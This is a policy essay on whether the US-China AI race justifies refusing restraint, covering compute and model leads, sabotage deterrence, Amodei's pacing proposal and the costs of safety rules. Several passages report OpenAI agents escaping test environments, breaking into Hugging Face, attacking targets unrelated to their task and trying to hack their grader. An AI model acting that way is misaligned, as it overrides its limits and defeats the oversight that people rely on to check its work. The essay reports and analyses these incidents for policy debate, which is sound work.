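In *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024), the political scientist Jeffrey Ding argues that a country becomes powerful by spreading technologies such as electricity and the computer more widely than its rivals, rather than by inventing them first. He argues that these technologies matter because almost every industry can use them, and that they raise productivity over decades. Spreading them, in his account, depends more on a large supply of ordinary engineers who can put them to work than on a few brilliant laboratories.

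Ding's cases include the late nineteenth century, when Germany led the world in chemicals but the United States overtook Britain as the leading economy. He attributes this to the spread of machine tools and interchangeable parts through American manufacturing. A century later, many Americans feared that Japan would overtake them because it led in consumer electronics and parts of the semiconductor industry. Ding argues that it didn't because American businesses made wider use of computers.

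If AI is like these technologies, a few months' lead in models will make very little difference. Anthropic partly agrees. It calls model quality the most important front in the competition, but accepts that China could make up for weaker models by adopting AI faster. In the less favourable of its two scenarios for 2028, Chinese models are slightly worse than American ones, but the balance of power still shifts towards China because its economy and armed forces make better use of AI.

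One good reply to Ding is that the technologies he studied all needed people to learn how to use them, while AI might do much of that work itself. An AI system that can redesign a factory's production line doesn't need a generation of engineers to learn the method first. Another is that some military uses don't require wide adoption, because a small team with one very good model could break into a rival's networks. So Ding's history is stronger evidence against the economic version of the strategic argument than against the military one.

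So far, AI has spread through the American economy gradually, as Ding would expect. In *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, a Federal Reserve staff paper, Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026) find that adoption is growing rapidly but that most firms use AI lightly or not at all. The effect on productivity appears small.

The effect on output is small too. In *The AI Boom's Two Engines*, the economist Jason Furman (2026) used the Federal Reserve's main model of the economy to estimate what would have happened without the boom in data centres. He found in November 2026 that the construction and equipment had raised American GDP by only about 0.3%, or about 0.6% including the extra spending encouraged by the accompanying rise in share prices. The investment was 1.3% of GDP above its earlier trend, but about a percentage point of that went on imported equipment.

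These numbers cover the cost of building AI's infrastructure and the spending that followed, but not the effects of using the AI once it is running. Furman thinks that productivity gains have begun, but he calls the signs "debatable and not large" and excludes them from the estimate. He also relied on a single model, which he warns in *What If?* tends to show small responses, partly because its builders estimated it from calmer periods. His projections for the end of 2028, of 0.45% if the spending levels off and 0.7% if it keeps growing, have the same limits.

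The estimate also doesn't compare countries, which any claim about strategic advantage has to do. If AI added one percentage point a year to American growth and nothing to China's, the American economy would gain about 10% on the Chinese one in a decade. That would be an immense amount of money, but it wouldn't let one country dominate the other. To give one country a decisive economic lead within ten years, AI would have to add several times as much growth, mostly in that country.

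### Sabotage and loss of control

A rival that expects to lose a decisive race can try to stop it. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, builds on this a theory of deterrence called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction. If one state tries to dominate the others through AI, its rivals have a strong reason to sabotage the project, because they lose whether it succeeds or goes out of control. They could start by spying on the project and secretly corrupting its training runs, then launch cyberattacks on its data centres or their power supply, and bomb the data centres as a last resort. The paper argues that the great powers are already in this position, and that an American "Manhattan Project" for superintelligence is therefore a bad idea.

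Katzke and Futerman describe the same attacks as a danger of racing. *Superintelligence Strategy* treats them as a source of stability, since a state that expects sabotage has less reason to seek domination. Whether the threat would deter anyone depends on how much rivals can see of each other's progress. Unlike an army massing at a border, an improvement in a training method may leave no outward sign, and progress may come in many small steps with no obvious moment to strike. A government might also doubt that a rival would risk war over a computer program. Still, even an uncertain threat of sabotage makes it less likely that a lead would bring domination, and so reduces D, the loss from letting the rival lead alone. The threat does little against an ordinary advantage, because no state would bomb a data centre to stop a rival from having slightly better software.

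The other obstacle to a decisive lead is keeping control of the systems. Abiri argues that racing ends with countries deploying systems that nobody can control, and a state gains no power from a system that doesn't do what it wants. This problem has already delayed developers. According to Parrack, OpenAI's agents (models that carry out tasks on their own) escaped from their test environments in the summer of 2026 and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI has since notified more than 100 organisations about misbehaving agents, and failed training runs, pauses and a cancelled release have set it back by weeks to months.

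A model that sometimes misbehaves can still be useful, for example to search for software flaws while people check its work. Imperfect control is a much more serious problem for gaining a decisive advantage, because to overwhelm another great power, a state would probably have to let AI make many decisions faster than anyone could check them.

### How long leads have lasted

Estimates of the American lead in models range from almost nothing to about nine months, depending on the measure. A popular measure comes from Arena, a website where people put a question to two anonymous models and vote for the better answer. The votes give each model a score that works like a chess rating. The *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), an annual survey from Stanford's institute for human-centred AI (HAI), uses these scores to compare the best American and Chinese models, and Fortune (2026) gives the report's rounded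 figures for 2023. The last column of the table converts the difference in scores into votes, using the standard formula for such ratings.

| Date | Best US model | Best Chinese model | Difference | Share of votes the US model should win |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| May 2023 | over 1,300 | under 1,000 | over 300 | about 85% or more |
| February 2025 | 1,405 | 1,400 | 5 | 51% |
| March 2026 | 1,503 | 1,464 | 39 | 56% |

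Stanford HAI puts the March 2026 gap at 2.7% and concludes that it has "effectively closed". The percentage means little because the scale has no natural zero. Adding 1,000 points to every score would reduce the gap to 1.6% without changing any votes. Abiri relies on the same kind of percentage, from the 2025 edition, when he writes that the gap fell from nine to two per cent in thirteen months. The 2026 edition gives 0.4% for the last of those months, February 2025, possibly because its scores correct for a model's writing style.

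By every version of the scores, a large American lead disappeared in less than two years. But the scores are based on votes for the answers people like, so two models that both answer everyday questions well will get similar scores even if one can do far harder work. Stanford HAI also cites research suggesting that companies improve their Arena scores partly by adapting to the site.

Harder tests show a wider gap. In July 2026, the British and American governments' AI testing bodies, UK AISI and CAISI, examined Kimi K3, a new model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, and reported the results in *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). They first gave it 41 known flaws in the software that runs Chrome's web pages and asked it to write working attacks. The best American models produced the most serious kind of attack, which lets an intruder run any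 code on the victim's machine, for an average of 20 flaws, and Kimi K3 for none. The testers then had it attack a simulated company network, a 32-step task that would take a human expert about 20 hours. It reached step 17 on average, against 28.5 for the best American models, though it finished all 32 steps in one of its ten attempts. The network had no defenders, so this test is weaker evidence about attacks on well-protected targets.

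In Freedom Frequency's *America and China*, the China analyst Dan Wang put the American lead at six to nine months in November 2026. Parrack estimates it at a few months. By Bostrom's standard, a lead that short would be decisive only if AI went from its present abilities to overwhelming ones within those few months.

Chinese companies also make many of their models open-weight, so anyone can download them, run them and remove their safeguards. The best open-weight model on Arena in March 2026 was the Chinese GLM-5, 49 points behind the best closed model. The gap between open and closed models had been 174 points in May 2023 and only 7 in August 2024, before new closed models widened it again. Chris McGuire wrote in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The Latest in U.S.-China AI Competition* that Kimi K3, whose weights Moonshot released in July, was probably the most capable open-weight model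 at the time. The previous November, the American testing body CAISI had judged an earlier Kimi model the best from China, though behind the leading American ones.

Each such release gives a capability to every country and criminal group with enough computers, and nobody can recall it. The newsletter Import AI (2026) quotes the British testers' warning that defenders "have a short window to prepare" before today's best cyber capabilities become available without safeguards. Defenders may have longer if, as Anthropic reports, Chinese labs have begun to keep their best models to themselves.

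### A small gap in scores and a large gap in chips

The American lead in computing power is much bigger. *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap* (Cottier and Bye, 2026), published by the research organisation Epoch AI, estimates the capacity of Huawei's site at Horinger in Inner Mongolia, one of the largest AI data centres in China. Cottier and Bye used satellite images of the cooling equipment to work out how much power the buildings can use, and Huawei's sales to estimate which chips were inside. They estimate that the site has the equivalent of 81,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, with a 90% range of 36,000 to 141,000. That is about 7% of the capacity of the world's largest AI data centre, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, with a range of roughly 3% to 12%.

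This comparison covers two sites, and other measures give quite different ratios. Parrack and Wang each estimate the total for the two countries. *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?* (Somala and Bye, 2026) compares the total compute that the leading chip companies produce. *The Chinese AI Infrastructure Boom* (Everlyn, Patel and Schaabi, 2026) puts the electrical capacity of data centres at 56 gigawatts in the United States and over 24 in China.

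| What is compared | US advantage | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Electrical capacity of data centres | about 2.3 times | Everlyn and colleagues |
| Compute of one leading lab in each country | about 3.5 times | Parrack |
| Total AI compute | 7 times | Freedom Frequency |
| Total AI compute | 9 times | Parrack |
| Colossus 2 and Horinger | about 14 times | Cottier and Bye |
| Compute produced by Nvidia and Huawei | about 25 times | Somala and Bye |

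China is strongest in electricity, which it has plenty of, and weakest in chipmaking, because export controls keep the most advanced manufacturing equipment out of its factories.

China can build models almost as good as American ones with a ninth of the compute for two reasons. First, scores compare the best single model from each country, and no lab trains its best model on all of its country's chips. American compute is spread over several large companies, so one lab's advantage over its Chinese counterpart is much smaller than nine to one. Second, models improve predictably with more compute, but each further improvement of the same size takes several times as much compute as the last, so even a large multiple yields only a modest improvement.

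Following is also cheaper than leading. A lab that is behind can read published research and avoid its competitors' failed experiments. It can also train its model on a better model's answers, which is called distillation. Anthropic accuses Chinese labs of distilling American models through thousands of fraudulent accounts. It also cites reports that Chinese firms use smuggled chips, and that Alibaba and ByteDance train their main models on American chips in South-East Asian data centres. Counts of the chips inside China leave out the compute that Chinese companies use abroad.

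Extra compute has its greatest effect on how much AI a country can run. Parrack estimates that the United States could put nine times as many AI workers into its economy and armed forces as China, even if their models were equally good. If China spent half of its compute on research and one American lab matched that amount, the United States would have 17 times as much compute as China left for everything else. If four American labs each matched it, the United States would have 14 times as much.

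The lead in computing power should last longer than the lead in models. A rival can copy a model in an afternoon by stealing its weights, the numbers that make up the trained model. Parrack considers the American lead "functionally illusory" as long as such theft is possible, and frontier labs are not on course to keep out a determined state. Nobody can steal a chip industry in the same way. Somala and Bye think Huawei is unlikely to catch up with Nvidia by 2030, and Cottier and Bye expect Horinger to remain far behind Colossus 2 until at least 2028. But extra AI workers are useful only to businesses and armies that have learned to use them, as Ding argues, and China would still have nuclear weapons however many AI workers the United States had.

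### Two companies and one discovery

On 5 December, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) jointly announced that each had found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. Their researchers found them separately while testing unreleased models. The weaknesses are in the mathematics, so fixing them requires moving to different algorithms. The companies told the US government first and have not published their methods. They see no immediate threat to the public, and the weaknesses don't affect the newer American post-quantum cryptography standards, which are designed to withstand quantum computers.

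A state that could read its rivals' messages while keeping its own secret would have a clear strategic advantage in war and in negotiation. It also wouldn't have to wait for factories or wide adoption, because finding weaknesses in encryption is a matter of reasoning. Outsiders can't judge how much these particular weaknesses would allow, because the companies haven't named the algorithms.

But neither company had the capability to itself. Both discoveries took place "in recent months", and the companies are withholding the exact dates, so the interval between them could have been days or months. Because both companies are American, with similar chips and overlapping pools of staff, their discoveries are weak evidence of what a Chinese lab can do, but better evidence that the leading lab doesn't keep a strategic capability to itself for long. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses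 with Claude* (2026) had also warned outsiders that AI could do this kind of work, describing in July how Mythos Preview found an attack on HAWK, a digital signature scheme meant for the post-quantum era.

The companies draw a similar lesson, writing that "American labs are not the only research labs". They cite the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser's view that slowing legitimate research won't stop adversaries from making the same discoveries. Her view applies the strategic argument's second premise to codebreaking. It also counts against the first premise, because a discovery gives only a short advantage if adversaries will soon make it too.

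That advantage shrinks further as the targets change their algorithms. Anthropic and OpenAI plan to move their systems to the new standards in the first half of 2027. On 2 December, the US government called for everyone to speed up the change. China can protect itself in the same way without a model that could find the weaknesses. But if the weaknesses affect encryption, changing algorithms later won't protect messages that a spy agency has already recorded.

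## Whether rivals would hold back too, and what restraint would cost

The premise that a rival will continue whatever we do is a prediction about foreign governments, and until autumn 2026 there was little evidence to test it against. Then the head of a leading American lab publicly asked for slower progress, and officials in Washington and Beijing replied. The next premise, that restraint would lose us the lead, depends more on the kind of restraint. A law that makes companies publish their safety policies slows them far less than one that stops them from training new models.

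### Why Amodei changed his mind

In January 2026, Amodei still thought slowing AI down was basically impossible, because autocracies would carry on if democracies held back. Puel (2026), in *Dario Amodei appelle à ralentir le développement de l’IA (texte intégral)*, contrasts that view with *We Must Pace the Frontier*, which Amodei published on 12 September.

Amodei gives two reasons for the change. The first is that AI had been advancing much faster since roughly the summer, mainly because it was doing more of the work of building its successors, a process known as recursive self-improvement. The second is that OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. By his account, the agents attacked targets that nobody had asked them to attack and that were unrelated to their task. They sacrificed themselves for the group's success and tried to hack the system that graded their work. The damage was small,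 but he fears that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm with the same faults could take over the entire internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

He opposed a pause in 2023 because he saw no good use for the extra time. Models then were too weak to show how a dangerous model would behave, and he compares studying them to doing psychology experiments on bacteria. He now thinks that researchers can learn a great deal from current models, and that an extra year or two of work on alignment could greatly reduce the risk. He uses "pacing" to mean that companies would take enough time to make their models safe and outsiders would confirm that they had, not that training would halt.

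Only the first of Amodei's three steps is unilateral. Anthropic immediately committed to giving the evaluators the kind of access its employees have, and Amodei asked governments to require the same of its competitors. The evaluators would check that a company keeps its safety commitments and report incidents, as resident supervisors do at some banks. This step doesn't slow development, but Amodei considers it essential for verifying any later promise to slow down. Puel calls Anthropic's unilateral measures the first of their kind from an AI lab, but modest. The other two steps would limit the pace of development, and both need coordination.

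### How much time the lead can buy

Amodei argues that democracies can slow down without China only by the length of their companies' lead over projects associated with the Chinese Communist Party, as Bauschard (2026) explains in *The Race to What?*. If they slow by more, the Chinese projects could pull ahead. Amodei writes that those projects "will run the alignment risks that US companies are carefully preventing". Even if the projects avoid disaster, he writes, China will be able to dominate democracies militarily, for example with AI-driven drones.

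This limit is tight, because estimates of the American lead in models go up to about nine months and Amodei wants a year or two. Democracies can't get that much time by using up their lead, so either the lead has to grow or China has to slow down too. He is trying for both. Associated Press' *China bristles at Anthropic CEO’s ‘fearmongering’ about its AI development* (2026) reports that he also called for the United States to keep restricting sales of advanced chips and chipmaking equipment to China. That makes the third step, an agreement with China, harder to reach, because he is also trying to hold back the country's AI industry.

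Bauschard, who writes a newsletter on education and AI, agrees that the United States can't simply stop while China continues. But he objects that Amodei never says what China would lead in, by how much or for how long. He thinks a lead matters when it changes what one side can do to the other, for example if China could attack American infrastructure in ways American systems couldn't detect or repair.

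He also accuses Amodei of a contradiction, because the essay warns that AI may escape human control and then treats Chinese AI as a weapon that China would control. That isn't quite fair, since Amodei expects military domination only if the Chinese projects avoid losing control. Amodei's claim that American companies are "carefully preventing" these risks is weaker. The incident that changed his mind happened at an American company, and he says that milder ones have happened across the industry, including at Anthropic. The accidents he describes are all American, yet his case for an American lead assumes that a Chinese developer would be more likely to cause a catastrophe.

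### The replies in Washington

Amodei's main competitors agreed with him within hours. *Dario Is Right* (Grech, 2026) quotes Sam Altman's promise that OpenAI would admit evaluators too, and Elon Musk's reply, "Dario is right." In July, more than 1,300 employees of frontier AI companies had already called on the US government to build the capacity to pace automated AI research through international coordination, according to the Institute for Progress (IFP). This is some reason to think American developers would accept limits that bind them all.

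Donald Trump rejected the idea while visiting Ireland. Grech reports that he said it would hand China an advantage and blamed the concern about AI on unnamed "negative forces". On 14 September, Trump called the efforts to slow AI a "SICK conspiracy" that could let China overtake the United States, and said that the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president. This differs from saying that the risk is real but worth taking, because if hostile people invented the danger, there is nothing to weigh against the American lead, and even a treaty that China kept perfectly would be pointless.

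A few days before the essay appeared, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that "nothing else would matter" if China pulled away on AI, and that "there is no day after tomorrow" if China wins (ChinaTechNews, *Bessent Says it Is Imperative For The U.S. To Win The AI Race*, 2026). Amodei cites Bessent in his essay and agrees that a Chinese lead would be a grave danger. They draw different conclusions because Bessent is talking about winning, while Amodei wants to stay ahead and use any leftover margin for safety.

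Other critics thought there was no room to slow down. In *Anthropic's AI slowdown plan is a gift to China*, Leavy (2026) writes that Trump "rightly declared" that whoever wins AI wins. Amodei's limit answers the charge in Leavy's title in principle, because a country that slows down by less than its lead stays ahead. But applying the limit requires measuring the lead, and estimates differ widely. A government that slowed down based on the highest estimate could end up half a year behind.

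Other critics think Amodei's plan is too timid. In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, written for the AI Futures Project, Lifland (2026) argues that making the risk very small would take many years of slower progress. The American lead is nowhere near that long, so he thinks an international deal is probably necessary. He wants the United States to pause AI research as soon as possible, to gain time and show China that it is serious, and then try very hard to negotiate. If the talks failed and China seemed determined to race, American developers would resume, as slowly as they could without losing, while the United States looked for ways to slow China down.

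Lifland therefore proposes unilateral restraint as an opening offer. The United States could lose whatever part of its lead China can close during the talks, so a deadline is important. Amodei, by contrast, would support a pause only as part of a verifiable global freeze that includes China, Betz (2026) reported on 7 December in *Anthropic CEO backs AI pause on one condition*.

### What Chinese officials and engineers have said

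On 14 September, Chinese Foreign Ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun answered a question about Amodei's essay by saying that "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would only disrupt global AI governance, and that all parties should work together. He neither accepted nor refused a slowdown. A government can make a general call for cooperation without committing to anything, so his answer is little evidence of what China would do if the United States offered to limit its own developers.

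In his own essay, published the day before, China's Minister of State Security accused "certain nations", meaning the United States, of using their advantage in AI to hinder innovation elsewhere, according to Associated Press. The minister is worried about a lead the United States already has, whereas American officials worry that China will gain one. A government that sees things this way will probably distrust any freeze that keeps the two countries in their current positions, especially if the chip controls stay in place. It might still agree to one in return for something it wants.

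Amodei's language may have made cooperation with China harder. A reader's letter in The Straits Times, *Anthropic CEO's China framing may spook the West out of AI cooperation* (2026), argues that it is unrealistic to call China "authoritarian" and a "grave danger" and then expect it to negotiate. The letter cites a study in which negative descriptions of an adversary made the public less willing to cooperate with it against a common threat, but concedes that the study did not cover political leaders. Leaders can tolerate harsh language when a deal suits them. Ronald Reagan called the Soviet Union an "evil empire" in 1983 and signed a treaty with it to scrap nuclear missiles in 1987.

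It is also unclear whether China is running the same race. In *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China*, Scott Alexander of the blog Astral Codex Ten describes China's strategy as "fast follow". He says China accepts that its models will be a year or two behind for about a decade while it catches up on chips, and meanwhile tries to get AI into factories, robots and weapons sooner than the United States does. Alexander thinks that most people in Chinese AI don't believe in recursive self-improvement or superintelligence, and names Liang Wenfeng, the head of DeepSeek, as an exception. He says this picture comes mostly from personal conversations. In *Andrew Lohn Testimony*, Lohn (2026) similarly told a congressional commission in April that it would be a mistake to assume that China shares the American fixation on the leading edge.

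If they are right, an American pause is less dangerous in one way, because China would not rush to use it to gain a decisive advantage. But a follower that sees no special danger at the frontier also has little reason to stop before reaching it. It would keep improving its models at its own pace, and might regard a proposed freeze as a trick to keep it in second place.

Chinese views may be changing. In November, the Communist Party's journal Qiushi published an article on an "intelligence explosion", a runaway process in which AI keeps building better AI. This matters because two governments are more likely to restrain themselves if both fear the same thing. But one article doesn't show that the leadership accepts the idea, let alone that it would give anything up because of it.

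Liu Shengyu, an engineer at DeepSeek, has written more frankly about the race in a blog post translated in *How Chinese AI Radicalizes* (Zhang, 2026). He writes kernels, the low-level programs that make AI calculations run efficiently on chips. He expects AI to write them as well as he does within six months to a year, which would automate one part of the work of building AI. He regrets this, but writes that while everyone else is racing, "I have no choice but to join". He sees no point in slacking off or sabotaging his company's training runs, because other companies' models would make his skills obsolete anyway.

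Here one DeepSeek employee applies the strategic argument to his own work, and he speaks only for himself. He continues because others will, which leaves open whether he would stop if they did. He also says he doesn't trust Anthropic or OpenAI to share advanced AI cheaply and openly, and he especially doesn't want Anthropic to control the most advanced models. A freeze that left American companies ahead would not address that objection.

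### Talks between the two governments

American and Chinese officials had been discussing AI for months before Amodei's essay. Lawder (2026) reported in *US, China Are Discussing AI Guardrails to Safeguard Most Powerful Models* that at the Beijing summit in May, they worked on a protocol to keep criminals and other non-state groups from exploiting the most powerful models. This is about the easiest subject for rivals to agree on, because both face the same hackers and terrorists and neither has to slow its own research.

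Bessent told an interviewer during the summit that China was interested in guardrails because the United States was ahead. If he is right, a country that gives up its lead also gives up its best means of getting the other side to negotiate, which is a good argument against slowing down before talks begin. But the lead may also make China less willing to accept a freeze, since the side that is behind has the most to lose from one.

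Two think tanks wanted the next round of talks to address the pace of AI development. The Center for American Progress urged both governments to share their fears about losing control of AI and begin discussing how to moderate the pace, though it did not expect the September dialogue to produce a treaty. IFP recommended that they write joint guidelines for rapid growth in AI capabilities and prepare ways to verify compliance.

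The state visit in September led to a hotline for AI incidents instead. A hotline lets either government warn the other, or ask what is happening, after something has gone wrong. It could stop an escaped AI system from being mistaken for an attack, but it doesn't slow either country down. Around 1 October, Trump rejected joint safety work with China. "Joint guardrails" were then announced on 20 November.

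None of this shows that China would match an American slowdown. The hotline and the protocol show that it will cooperate on AI when doing so requires little of it. Guardrails against misuse and other joint safety work would require much less of either country than a slowdown. Only verifiable limits on development would count as matched restraint. However, the plainest refusal in the sequence came from the American president. People who say China would never agree are guessing, and the United States has so far done little to find out whether they are right.

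The AI Futures Project also disputes the premise, on different grounds. In its view, China's progress depends partly on American progress, so slowing American companies would slow Chinese ones too by leaving them less capable American models to draw on. If this is true, "whatever we do" is wrong even if the Chinese government never promises anything.

### Whether each side could check the other

A matched slowdown needs some way to catch cheating. In *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are*, Choussat and Khoja (2026) propose that the two countries give auditors comprehensive access to the major AI companies, in reply to sceptics who think that catching cheating would take futuristic technology. These auditors would do much the same job as the evaluators Anthropic has agreed to admit, so Amodei's unilateral step could serve as a trial of the method.

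Auditors who can see whether a lab is complying can probably also see how it trains its models. Each government would worry that the other's inspectors were stealing secrets, and the United States, as the leader, has more to lose from theft. Using auditors from a neutral country would reduce the problem but not remove it. A government could also hide a project outside the companies that the auditors visit. Hiding a frontier AI project is harder than hiding a small weapons laboratory, because training a leading model takes an enormous number of chips and a lot of electricity, but improvements in efficiency would make hiding one easier over time.

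An agreement to hold back doesn't need perfect verification. If a country can tolerate its rival gaining two months, it needs inspections that would reveal cheating within two months. A country with a long lead can accept a weaker agreement than one that is only slightly ahead, so it has to choose between using up its lead now and saving it as insurance against cheating.

### Four kinds of restraint

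Politicians who say that regulation would lose the race rarely specify the regulation. At the Paris AI summit in 2025, Vice President JD Vance warned that "excessive regulation of the AI sector could kill a transformative industry". That is true by definition if the regulation is excessive enough. The measures that people actually propose restrict very different things:

| Restraint | What the developer may still do | Main cost to the country's lead |
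|---|---|---|
| Disclosure and testing | Train and sell models as before | Staff time, and any wait for test results |
| Delayed release | Use the new model internally, including for research | Lost revenue and slower adoption |
| Slower training | Improve its models at a reduced pace | Up to a month for each month of delay |
| Full stop | Sell and apply its existing models | The whole lead, if the stop lasts long enough and the rival goes on |

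Delaying a release may even protect a lead in research, because rivals can't train their systems on the answers of a model they can't access, while the developer can keep using it to build the next one. But because the developer can still use the model, a delay does little to reduce the danger of losing control. OpenAI's agents escaped from test environments, so a rule that only governed sales would not have stopped them.

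### Alexander's estimate of what safety rules cost

In 2025, Alexander tried to estimate the cost of the cheapest kind of restraint, using California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and a proposed federal bill. These would require the biggest AI companies to publish their safety policies and the rules their models are supposed to follow, to protect whistleblowers, and to test whether their models could help someone attack infrastructure or build biological weapons. If the tests found that they could, the company would have to tell the government.

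He began with two nonprofits that already do similar testing, METR and Apollo Research, and estimated their budgets at $5 million and $15 million a year. Allowing for higher salaries at a big company, he assumed OpenAI would need $25 million to replicate the work. He expected GPT-6 to cost at least $25 billion to train, so testing would add about 0.1%. People at AI labs told him most of the cost would come from complexity, personnel and delay, and suggested a figure ten times higher, or 1% of training costs. He allowed another 1% for the next set of demands, which he expected to be outside audits and technology to verify the location of chips.

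Alexander estimated that America has ten times as much computing power as China, which he equated with a lead of one to two years. If safety rules made training 2% more expensive, American companies could train a model about 9.8 times as big as China's best instead of 10 times. Since each doubling of compute adds about the same amount of time to the lead, the 2% loss would shorten it by roughly three to six days.

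This estimate is weakest in its treatment of delay. More money and chips can't recover a month that a company spends waiting for an auditor's approval, and a month is a large part of a six-to-nine-month lead. Alexander included delay in his 1%, but that figure came from an informal survey of people he doesn't name. The estimate also covers a limited set of rules. The bills he assessed didn't require anyone to wait for permission, and he dismissed a pause because most of its supporters wanted a mutual one, so the estimate doesn't cover Lifland's proposal that the United States should pause first.

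Still, the estimate would have to be too low by a very large factor before disclosure and testing erased the United States' lead. If they cost 10% of what training costs instead of 2%, the lead would shrink by two weeks to a month.

### When small costs add up

A critic could accept all this and still object that the effects of many rules add up. Alexander considers a case in which his 1% should be 10% and there are ten such rules. Together they would double the cost of training and cut the American advantage from 10:1 to 5:1. By his conversion, the US would lose about four to seven months, which is as long as many estimates of its current lead in models.

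Alexander responds by pointing to the larger effect of chip export policy. The Institute for Progress projected that in 2026 the United States would add 31 times as much compute as China if nobody smuggled chips, and 10 times as much if smuggling continued at its usual rate. If the United States allowed direct sales of advanced chips, it would add only about twice as much. Yet some of the loudest opponents of safety rules want to sell those chips. Alexander's main example is David Sacks, the White House adviser on AI, who opposed safety regulation, citing competition with China, and also worked to loosen the export controls.

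If someone opposes AI rules but supports chip sales to China, there is good reason to doubt that China is their main worry. This doesn't answer a critic who opposes both. That critic is right that legislators should consider the total burden of the rules, not only the burden the latest bill adds.

The total cost depends heavily on whom the rules apply to. Alexander worries much more about laws like the Colorado AI Act of 2024 than about rules for frontier developers. Under that act, businesses, schools and hospitals that use AI to make decisions about people must assess it for discrimination every year, notify the people affected and let them appeal. A company with a $25 billion training budget can afford a few more lawyers, but a small firm may decide not to use AI at all. If national power comes from wide adoption, as Ding argues, rules for ordinary users could do more strategic damage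 than rules for frontier developers.

Some safety rules could also lengthen the American lead. SB 53 makes companies report how they protect their unreleased models, which gives them a reason to improve their defences against Chinese spies. Technology that tracks chips would help catch smugglers. Modest rules that prevent an accident may also prevent the much harsher rules that a frightened legislature would pass after one. Alexander doesn't quantify these benefits, and he concludes that nobody yet knows whether safety rules help or hurt the American position on balance.

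### Evidence from environmental rules

Abiri goes further and argues that regulation often speeds innovation. He writes that companies report that well-designed rules streamline development, and that investors prefer markets with clear rules because uncertainty about liability can paralyse a firm. He gives the car industry as an example, claiming that environmental standards did not kill it but "created Tesla and BYD".

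As he acknowledges, much of the research on regulation and innovation is about environmental rules. He cites a 1995 article by Michael Porter and Claas van der Linde, who argued that properly designed environmental rules can lead firms to innovations whose benefits partly or fully offset the cost of compliance, or even exceed it. In a more cautious 2017 review, Antoine Dechezleprêtre and Misato Sato found that the effects on competitiveness were generally small and that regulation can spur innovation in cleaner technologies.

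The review supports the claim that regulation needn't ruin an industry, but it gives less support to the claim that regulation speeds up an industry's progress. Pollution rules led firms to invent cleaner technology, so by analogy AI safety rules would lead AI firms to invent better safety techniques. Those techniques might make AI more useful, since customers want systems that do what they ask, but they wouldn't necessarily produce a more capable model sooner.

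The timescales also differ. A carmaker that spends three years adapting to an emissions standard can recover the cost over the following decade, but a lab six months ahead of its rival doesn't have three years to adapt. Abiri's other argument, that leads in AI don't last, is therefore stronger. If the lead will be gone in a few months anyway, a rule that delays a lab by a few weeks makes hardly any difference to national power.

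### Slower training and a full stop

Limits on the pace of research are a more serious restraint than paperwork. Parrack examines a policy of deliberately keeping frontier research below its maximum speed, for example by capping the compute labs spend on it, while they continue to sell and use AI. He thinks the United States can accept the slowdown because its advantage in chips is much larger than its lead in models.

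His figures imply that American labs have a good deal of compute to spare. If research speed rises with roughly the square root of compute, an American lab with 3.5 times the compute of its Chinese counterpart could match its speed with less than 30% of its own chips. If it used twice the Chinese lab's compute for research, it would be about 40% faster and could use the other 43% of its chips for safety, security and serving customers. A steadier pace might also avoid setbacks like OpenAI's, and it would give labs time to protect their models from theft.

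Parrack considers several ways American restraint could go wrong. China might pool its compute in one project while American labs stay divided, export controls might fail, or the United States might misjudge its lead and fall behind. The last is the most worrying because Chinese labs have begun to keep their best models private, so an American regulator might not learn that it had slowed American labs too much until it was too late to catch up.

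How much the United States would lose by slowing down also depends on how China's pace responds. Suppose the United States is six months ahead and both countries normally advance at the same speed. If American labs drop to half speed and China doesn't slow at all, the lead is gone after a year, and progress at the frontier has been delayed by six months, which is the limit Amodei sets. If China slows to three-quarters of its usual speed because it has less American work to learn from, the lead lasts two years, and the delay grows to a full year. In this invented example, even a partial Chinese slowdown, without a treaty, doubles the possible delay.

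If the United States stopped completely, however, China could still copy what American developers had already done. Copying is quick, so China might not slow down much until it had nearly caught up. After that, it would have to do its own experiments and make its own mistakes, and its progress might slow considerably. The loss of American help would therefore do more to keep China from getting far ahead than to keep it behind.

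A stop also needn't be permanent. If American companies kept their staff and chips during a six-month pause with a fixed end, the United States might lose its lead in models, but the companies could resume with several times as much compute as their Chinese competitors and would have the means to regain it. Under an indefinite ban, companies would stop buying chips, researchers would move abroad or into other work, and the advantage in compute would shrink every year. Even a very large American lead wouldn't outlast such a ban, which is why PauseAI, which campaigns to halt frontier development, asks mainly for a treaty that China would also have to sign.

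## Strategic claims made for dangerous pathogen research

American biologists have defended gain-of-function research with an argument close to the strategic one. In December 2024, when Congress was considering a ban on federal funding for such work as part of two spending bills, the American Society for Microbiology, or ASM (2024), sent the leaders of the appropriations committees a letter opposing it. Fourteen other organisations also signed, including the Association of American Universities, the biotechnology company Centivax, Veterans for Common Sense and the University of Wisconsin–Madison, where Kawaoka made one of the two airborne bird flu viruses. The signatories wrote that a ban "would diminish U.S. leadership in the scientific community", harm public health and leave American troops exposed to biological attack.

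### Prestige, biodefence and public health

Only some of these claims need a rival.

| Claim | What a ban would cost | Does it depend on a rival doing the same work? |
|---|---|---|
| Prestige | American leadership in science | Yes. If every country stopped, none would overtake another |
| Biodefence | Knowledge that the armed forces need to assess threats and protect troops | Partly. Somebody must want biological weapons, but they needn't be doing the same research |
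| Public health | Research on influenza, SARS and other infections | No. Viruses evolve whatever any government does |

The signatories don't name a country that would take the lead if the United States gave it up, or explain what the lead is good for. The United States does lead, since Americans contributed to about half of the world's published gain-of-function studies, according to a 2023 review cited in Undark's *The Elusive Payoff of Gain-of-Function Research*. But most of that work is routine, and a country gains no obvious economic or military power by being first to make a flu virus spread more easily.

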